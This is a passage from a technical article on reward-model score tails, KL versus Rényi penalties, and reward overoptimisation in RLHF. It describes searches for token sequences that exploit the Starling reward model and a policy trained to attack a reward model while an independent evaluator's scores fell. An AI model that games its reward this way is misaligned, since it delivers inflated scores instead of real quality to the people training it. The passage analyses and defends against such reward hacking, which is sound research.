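### What the measured scores look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences generated by a chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the generated text. Starling's scores for random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier made the result ambiguous.

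For those random tokens, the Hill estimator levelled off near 0.20. Kwa and colleagues don't say whether this is the tail index or its reciprocal, but only the reciprocal fits their ordinary-looking histogram. If the index were 0.20, the largest of 30,000 scores would be about $10^{22}$ times a typical one. The index is therefore 5, which implies a finite variance.

If the true tail index were 5, the scores would still be heavy-tailed and their theorem would apply. But the corresponding Hill estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a power law, because the estimator gives about 0.21 for the top 5% of a standard normal distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. The estimate also depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary for Bradley–Terry scores.

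Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model but gain only 0.019 in average reward. They report a gain of 0.026, which doesn't match their other figures. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so higher-scoring ones may exist.

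More recent but limited evidence also points to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and found that the upper tails were close to a normal distribution with a cut-off. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data.

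Some reports of heavy-tailed scores use the term differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. In its model, a tail parameter of 4 puts about 32% of responses within 0.01 of the maximum. This crowding near an upper limit isn't evidence of a power law.

Estimates of tail shape can also be misleading. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) analysed toxicity scores between 0 and 1 for four language models and found apparent tail indices of about 0.8 to 1.1. But the scores were crowded against their upper limit, and the tails looked light after a transformation removed that limit. A small pilot also suggested a large difference in tail shape between two conditions, but the difference almost disappeared with 15 times as many prompts. Zhou notes that the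 problem with bounded scores doesn't affect the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who used unbounded rewards but didn't test whether their estimate was stable across thresholds.

### Replacing the KL penalty

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each response, so a huge increase for a few rare responses costs little. Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ averages a power of the same ratio instead:

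$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_y P(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

It approaches KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average reward if the rewards are sub-Weibull, meaning that for some positive $K$ and $\theta$

$$P(|X|\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\left(-(t/K)^\theta\right).$$

Normal distributions satisfy this with $\theta = 2$ and exponential ones with $\theta = 1$. Tails with $\theta$ below 1 count as heavy here, but even these eventually fall faster than any power of $t$, so all their moments are finite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any power law, including those with a tail index below two.

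We can work out the power-law case by applying the Rényi penalty to the policy constructed earlier. If the starting model exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$ and the new policy does so with probability $c/t$, then for large $t$

$$D_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\!\left(1+c^\alpha\,t^{\,a(\alpha-1)-\alpha}\right).$$

The cost falls to zero if $a$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

| Penalty | Tail indices (above 1) at which the policy costs almost nothing |
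|---|---|
| KL | all |
| Rényi, order 2 | below 2 |
| Rényi, order 3 | below 1.5 |
| Rényi, order 4 | below 1.33 |
| Rényi, order 10 | below 1.11 |

At order 2, infinite variance matters again. If the starting model's rewards have standard deviation $s$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average reward to

$$s\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1},$$

which is useless when $s$ is infinite. An order-4 penalty would still limit the gain at a tail index of 1.5. A bounded reward avoids the need to choose an order, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can cause problems of its own when the real stakes are heavy-tailed.

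Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties in training. They made a proxy reward heavier-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall, because they gave every penalty the same weight and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence.

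They then trained a model to attack a reward model with unusual token sequences, without adding a heavy tail by hand. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, and an independent reward model's scores eventually fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. A reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary responses can therefore produce a heavier tail once training starts to exploit it. The experiment didn't show that the new tail was a power law.

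### What score tails reveal about raters

None of these experiments measured how much raters' judgements of the same response differ. A reward model can produce light-tailed scores even if raters' preference strengths have infinite variance, because Bradley–Terry training compresses large differences when the rater noise is Cauchy. Starling's scores are even weaker evidence about people, because its developers trained it on feedback from AI models.

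Heavy-tailed scores wouldn't show that rater disagreement is heavy-tailed, either. In the token attack, the reward model gave extreme scores to sequences unlike anything raters normally judge, so those scores came from the model's own errors. Researchers could train a separate reward model for each rater and compare the models' scores for the same response, but with binary labels, the largest scores would still depend mainly on when training stopped.
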